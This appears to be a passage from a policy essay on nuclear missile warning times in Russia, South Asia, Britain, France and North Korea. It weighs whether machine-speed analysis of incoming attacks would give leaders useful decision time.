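Russian leaders have complained for years about missiles near their borders, much as Soviet leaders did about Pershing II. In 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin said that missiles based there could reach Moscow in seven to ten minutes, or five if they were hypersonic. Seven minutes is about right for a ballistic missile launched from Kharkiv, in eastern Ukraine, about 650 km from Moscow. A hypersonic missile would have to average about Mach 7 to cover that distance in five.

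No such missiles were in Ukraine when Putin spoke. In 2024, after the United States and Germany announced plans to station long-range American missiles in Germany, Putin said they could reach targets in Russia in about ten minutes. The planned missiles were conventional, but Russian officers could not be sure from a radar track that an incoming missile was not nuclear.

Russia's satellite warning has been unreliable. Its last Soviet-designed warning satellites failed in about 2014, and it launched the first of a new type, Tundra, in November 2015. By the end of 2022 it had launched six, fewer than planned. A chain of modern radars surrounds the country, but Ukrainian drones attacked one at Armavir, in southern Russia, in May 2024. A gap in satellite cover would matter most if a submarine fired from an unexpected direction, because radar alone would detect the missile later.

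Russia has one of the forces best able to survive an attack. It has well over 100 mobile ICBM launchers and about a dozen missile submarines, though it keeps many of the submarines in port. A few missiles near Moscow could threaten Russia's leaders but not the launchers in Siberian forests. If its leaders were killed, Russia would apparently rely on Perimeter, a retaliation system that waits for explosions before it acts.

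Russian doctrine does allow an earlier response. The version Putin approved in November 2024 lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. It does not specify whether software may supply that information, and Russia has made no public commitment to human control as specific as those of the United States, Britain and France. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about countries' positions in general. When Donald Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they called for more dialogue on nuclear risks but announced nothing on AI in nuclear forces, according to Al Bayan.

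### India and Pakistan

Islamabad and Delhi are about 680 km apart, and a ballistic missile would cover the distance in about seven minutes. A radar near Delhi could detect it once it climbed to about 36 km, just over a minute after launch. Better satellites could therefore add only about a minute of warning.

Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have infrared warning satellites. India has long-range radars developed for missile defence, and Pakistan relies mainly on air-defence radars. Without a second kind of sensor in addition to radar, neither country could apply the American confirmation rule.

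Two recent incidents between India and Pakistan show how little time officers can have to assess an incoming missile. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. The flight lasted less than seven minutes, and Pakistan did not retaliate. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts how the two countries fought for several days in May 2025, in a conflict that quickly grew to include Indian strikes deep inside Pakistan. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos approaching an air base near Rawalpindi was nuclear.

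The problem is real, although Sanaullah had political reasons to stress the danger. Software could have identified the missile in a second without determining what was inside it, and Pakistan learned that the warhead was conventional only when it exploded.

India and Pakistan each have fewer than about 200 warheads. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and has at least two missile submarines, too few to guarantee that one is always on patrol. Pakistan makes no such promise and has no missile submarines. It relies on mobile missiles, aircraft and tunnels, and its narrow territory gives it less room to disperse its forces than Russia or China has.

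India told United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2025 that human judgment was essential. SIPRI (2026) adds that India, like China, has not endorsed the declarations from the REAIM summits, a series of international meetings on military AI. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, warned the UN Security Council that AI would compress decision time. These general statements reveal little about either country's warning crews.

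### Britain and France

Russia says it has stationed the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, in Belarus, about 1,850 km from London and Paris. A ballistic missile on a normal trajectory would cover that distance in about 11 minutes. Britain has a large warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire and receives American satellite data. France began testing two small infrared satellites in 2009 but has no full warning constellation of its own.

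Neither government needs to launch within those 11 minutes. Each has four missile submarines and keeps at least one at sea, as Britain has done since 1969 and France since 1972. With four boats, one can patrol while others train, prepare or undergo repairs. Since 1998 Britain has said that its submarine would normally need several days' notice to fire, which is too long for a government that planned to launch on warning.

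The British prime minister also writes each submarine's commander a sealed letter to open if an attack destroys the government. Like Lowther and McGiffin's plan, this lets a leader decide in advance. But the commander opens the letter only after checking for signs that the state has collapsed, which might take days, and no computer has to identify an attack from its first few minutes.

A force this small can absorb few losses. If an adversary had a 10 per cent chance of destroying the only submarine on patrol, there would be the same chance that nothing at sea survived. With two submarines on patrol, and an independent 10 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of losing both would be 1 per cent. France also has nuclear-armed aircraft, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for a larger arsenal.

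In *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, Cimbala and Lowther (2024) worry that leaders with small arsenals may feel they must use them or lose them. They see the greatest danger with the American bombs that NATO keeps for allied aircraft, since an attack could destroy the bombs on their bases. But they also write that, with Russian hypersonic weapons so close, the "only viable option" for Europe may be a secure force that can survive a first strike. Lowther, who co-wrote the "dead hand" article, thus favoured survivability as Europe's response to short warning.

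### When faster assessment would help

The American launch timeline allows a rough comparison of these cases. Briefing the president and launching a silo missile together take about 12 minutes, or 9 with instant analysis, and the rest of the incoming missile's flight time is left for thinking. The table applies these figures to other countries as if each had American satellites and silo missiles ready to fire, and it leaves out any wait for radar.

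| Attack | Flight time | Thinking time, normal analysis | Thinking time, instant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missile, 2,500 km from Beijing | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Belarus to London or Paris | 11 minutes | none | 2 minutes |
| Eastern Ukraine to Moscow (hypothetical) | 7 minutes | none | none |
| Islamabad to Delhi, or the reverse | 7 minutes | none | none |
| South Korea to Pyongyang, 200 km | 4 minutes | none | none |

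On these assumptions, instant analysis makes a decision possible only when the flight lasts between 9 and 12 minutes. People can already decide in time if the flight is longer, though three more minutes would help. If it is shorter, the missile lands before even a perfectly informed leader could act. Britain and France are in the range where speed would help most, but their submarines make that speed unnecessary.

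A government could shift that range by cutting out the conference. A leader who decided alone might be briefed by minute 5, or by minute 2 with instant analysis. Faster analysis would then be decisive for flights of four to seven minutes, which includes an attack on Delhi or Islamabad. This is the strongest case for machine-speed assessment. But one person would have about three minutes to decide on a nuclear war, probably with evidence from only one kind of sensor and no advisers to question the assessment.

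Time pressure would also affect the quality of the decision. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to an academic roundtable, cites evidence that people under intense pressure rely more on mental shortcuts. A leader with three minutes to decide would be likely to accept whatever the machine reported.

### Countries that cannot build a submarine force

Survivable nuclear forces are expensive. In 2015 Britain estimated that four new missile submarines would cost £31 billion, more than four times Pakistan's annual defence budget. Submarines also need trained crews, secure bases and reliable communications, which take decades to develop, so advising Pakistan to copy Britain would be of little use.

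Mobile launchers and tunnels are cheaper. If a country had 50 hidden launchers and an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, five would survive on average. If the attacker's successes were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be about 99.5 per cent. A new way of finding launchers could put all of them at risk at once, which is why the Chinese researchers' fear of American AI matters to weaker states too. Decoys, more tunnels and frequent movement would counter that threat more directly than faster warning.

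Dispersing launchers is also dangerous, because an adversary that sees them leave their bases may conclude that an attack is coming. Crews hiding in forests need either working communications or authority to fire without them. According to the same roundtable introduction, countries whose forces become vulnerable may adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire.

North Korea has already moved toward automatic launch. It has no known missile warning satellites, and a ballistic missile fired from 200 km away in South Korea could reach Pyongyang in about four minutes. Under a law passed in September 2022, its forces will launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not mention AI, and officers with prior orders could carry out the strike.

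For a government in this position, a machine that only assesses the warning would bring little benefit, because the leader might be dead before giving an order. The government is therefore under pressure to let a machine or an officer launch without one. But a poor country also tends to have the fewest sensors and the least data for testing its software, so it would be automating the launch decision where false alarms are hardest to detect. Officers with advance authority could at least wait for an explosion and try to contact the capital before firing, as long as some of their launchers were well hidden.
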